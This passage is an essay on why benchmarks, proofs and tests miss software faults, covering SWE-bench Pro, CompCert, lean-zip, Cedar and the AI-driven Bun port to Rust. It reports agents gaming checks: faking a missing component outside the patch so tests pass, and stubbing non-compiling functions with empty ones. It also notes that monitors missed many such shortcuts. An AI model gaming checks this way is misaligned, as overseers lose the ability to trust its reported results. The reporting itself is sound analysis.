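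Blocking internet access can also remove information that an agent legitimately needs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some bug reports depend on linked pages or images, but blocks web access anyway because the risk of leaked solutions is greater. This makes the results less informative about ordinary work, in which programmers look things up all the time.

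Isolated grading means applying the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, where nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. Dan and colleagues found that this matters even with the internet blocked, because some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside the patch. Their programs passed in the agents' own workspace but failed in the clean copy. A fake inside the patch would also end up in the clean copy, so someone still has to inspect the patches.

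Inspecting records of a model's attempts is another defence against shortcuts. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, now requires a full record of every successful attempt and gives no credit for solutions found online. Reading the records takes time, and the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed at least a third of the shortcuts on realistic tasks.

Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, isolated the grading and repaired SWE-bench Pro, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. They fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 percent on the 642 that remain, so today's best models do not need to look up the answers. They may still remember some answers, because developers had published the solutions before the models were trained.

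## The record of specifications in working software

People find out what the checks missed when working software has to run on networks that lose messages and read files that attackers have written. A benchmark ends before that, with a pass or fail result.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers and has to stay consistent when some of them fail. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had published machine-checked proofs of correctness. The team found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash, and others made them return wrong results to users. None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

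| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A network message that arrives twice makes the stored data inconsistent |
| Specification | 3 | The specification does not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool counts a crash of the prover as a successful check |

Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. A proof about a distributed system relies on assumptions about the network, such as that no message arrives twice. Real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so the connecting code has to discard the copy. If it doesn't, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the running system.

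The 16 bugs were concentrated where proved code meets unproved code, so Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for that boundary. The tests can automatically detect 13 of the bugs, though the researchers designed them after finding the bugs.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues published tests of CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs, so the compilers served as pseudo-oracles for one another.

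"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found errors in the front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. They found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs in their optimisation steps.

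One CompCert problem was in the specification. The proof relies on a formal description of the processor, and the PowerPC description left out the rule that a certain number in an instruction must fit into 16 bits. CompCert sometimes produced larger numbers. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them, so the mistake caused an error message instead of a wrong program.

### A compression library verified in Lean

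In 2026 ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the new version, lean-zip. A presentation on Lean's website describes the code as proved correct. One of the main theorems covers a round trip, and in simplified form it states that

```lean
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

for any data smaller than a gigabyte. On its own, this is a weak specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it, and so does a compressor whose files no other program can read. The agents also proved results about the individual algorithms, and lean-zip passed a test suite. But the round-trip theorem does not cover files that lean-zip's own compressor did not make, and an attacker would send exactly such a file.

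To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The tester had Claude do the work, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105.8 million executions in all. It found two bugs:

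- **A missing check in the archive parser.** A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains. The parser requests that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashes the program. The standard `unzip` program makes the comparison.
- **An overflow in Lean's runtime**, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The largest number it can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that into them.

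Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. The runtime is written in C++, and proofs about Lean programs assume it works. Both bugs can be triggered through the size stated in a ZIP file, which the parser didn't check, and stating the largest possible size triggers the overflow. A single comparison in the parser would therefore have protected lean-zip from both bugs, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

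The tester found no error in the code that the proofs cover, so the post's title is a little unfair to Lean. But it is easy to misjudge which code a proof covers. The tester lists the archive parser as unverified at the start of the post, then describes all the code in the experiment, including the ZIP handling, as verified.

The clean result for the proved code also adds little to the proof that compression loses no data, though it is good evidence that the code is memory-safe. Claude's tools detect crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong text without crashing. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and Claude attributed the clean result to Lean's type system.

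Regehr, posting as regehr (2026), likened the result to his experience of fuzzing CompCert about 15 years earlier.

Developers can choose what they trust, but they have to trust something. SampCert is a Lean library that Amazon uses to add random noise to statistics, which protects the privacy of the people in the data. Its developers wrote their own tool to extract the code that runs, so users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

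### Running the model beside the program

Proving things about production code is hard because programmers write it for speed and change it often. An alternative is to write a second, simpler version as an executable specification, prove theorems about that, and run both versions on the same inputs, which is called differential testing. A person then examines every disagreement. Csmith's comparison of compilers is also differential testing, but none of the compilers serves as the reference.

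Amazon uses the method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. The production version is in Rust. Cedar's developers also wrote a much shorter model in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it. A generator produces random rules, users and requests, and both versions decide whether to allow each request.

Suppose a rule lets managers open a file, but a user's record has no job title. Cedar ignores rules it cannot evaluate and denies requests that no rule permits, so the model denies this user's request. If the Rust program allowed it, the test would report the exact rule, user and request. The developers would then have to work out whether the program had a bug, the model had a mistake, or they had never decided what should happen.

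In 2024 Cedar's developers reported finding 4 bugs while writing proofs and 21 more through random testing, which included millions of comparisons with the model. All 4 bugs found while writing proofs were in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Some of the 21 came from testing parts that have no model. For those parts, the developers checked general properties, such as whether a rule stays the same after the program prints it and reads it back.

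Differential testing cannot reveal a mistake that the model and the program share. Proving the theorems can reveal such a mistake, but only if it violates a property that somebody thought to state. For example, the proof would fail for a model that let a permission override a prohibition.

### An old program as the specification

Developers who rewrite a program in another language already have a version that does roughly what users want, so they can compare the new code with the old and reuse the old program's tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest well-documented case. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He wanted to move it from Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing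 Bun.

In May 2026 about 64 instances of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner had them follow the old code almost line by line, so that anyone could compare the two. He used four kinds of check:

- **The Rust compiler** reported about 16,000 errors once the agents had untangled the dependencies between modules.
- **AI reviewers** read each change in a separate conversation and looked for reasons why it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code freed a piece of memory while another library was still using it.
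- **The existing test suite** is written in TypeScript, so it works with either version of Bun. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks.
- **Sumner** read much of the code beside the original and confirmed that the tests were really running.

The agents took at least one shortcut like those in the experiments with visible tests. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced functions that did not compile with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

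On 14 May the new version passed every test on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged it. The agents could see the tests throughout. But the suite had already been testing the Zig version, so its expected results did not come from the agents' reading of the code, as they would have if the agents had written the tests themselves.

### What the tests missed

By 8 July, before the stable release, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broken in the new one. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. He explains four of the faults:

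| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust leaves the contents of a `debug_assert!` out of release builds, while Zig always runs the equivalent code | Live reloading of some web pages broke, but only in release builds |
| The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, and the Rust function stops the program | Reading such text crashed Bun |
| An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had 2,048 | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded |
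| The new code looked for colour codes after inserting a package name, not before | The name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

Even a million checks can miss such faults if none of them uses text with an odd number of bytes or a project with 300,000 file names. The old program gave the right answer in all four cases, so running both versions on the same input would have exposed each fault, but only if somebody had chosen an input that triggered it.

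An old program used as a specification can also contain mistakes. While fixing the limit on file names, the developers found that the agents had copied an old mistake, the use of a position one past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written outside the list without warning, whereas the Rust version stops.

An improvement can also fail an old test. One test required Bun to report an error when reading data nested 25,000 levels deep, because the old parser ran out of space. The new parser needed less space and could read the data, so it failed the test.

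Bun's first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August. The release notes for the next version, two weeks later, label at least 14 of the problems it fixed as regressions in the first Rust version. One made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early, and another stopped Bun from finding computers on some private networks. The notes do not trace these faults to the port, and some probably have other causes, since the first Rust version also contained rewritten networking modules and many new features (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

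Some breakage was deliberate. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of the upgrade, lists four things that stopped working in two small programs. One is that settings files with loose syntax no longer load, because Bun now enforces the format's rules strictly. A test comparing the two versions would report this as a difference, and a person would have to decide that the new behaviour was right.

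Bun has a second specification in Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript that Bun aims to replace. The new release passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than the previous major version did. It cannot match both Node and the old Bun where the two differed.

Sumner's team relied more directly on comparison for a later project. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a type checker, which finds mismatched data types in TypeScript code. It is a port of Microsoft's checker and passes all 51,210 official conformance tests. Sumner considered these tests insufficient for such a complex program, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and ran both checkers on them. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Misconfiguring the projects makes the comparison much more demanding, because two checkers can agree on a project without errors by printing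 nothing.

### Undiscovered bugs and missing comparisons

A clean record may only mean that nobody has found the fault yet, as with the bugs in Lean's kernel. The overflow in Lean's runtime affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. Six years of processor time went into searching for bugs in CompCert, and 19 hours into lean-zip. Neither search found a bug in the proved code, but the CompCert result supports much more confidence.

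Further searching keeps finding more bugs. After the port, Bun's developers started fuzzing all its parsers around the clock. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes to code that had already passed the whole test suite. Some of the bugs may have been copied from the old version, so their number does not measure the quality of the translation.

It is even harder to say how the same software would have fared without the checks. The compiler study comes closest to showing this, because Yang and colleagues tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation steps, which is strong evidence for verification, but CompCert also performed fewer optimisations than its largest rivals and so had less room for mistakes. The agents that wrote lean-zip did not write a version without proofs to compare it with.

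Some comparisons between the Rust version of Bun and its predecessor favour the Rust version. Prisma, a database company, found that the old version's pool of database connections stopped working after a server had been paused and resumed. According to Sumner, a Prisma engineer reported that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly. This comparison doesn't show whether one way of checking a program works better than another. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the port, but no such team did it, so nobody knows how many regressions they would have caused. Measuring what the AI reviewers contributed would require repeating the port without them and counting what broke.
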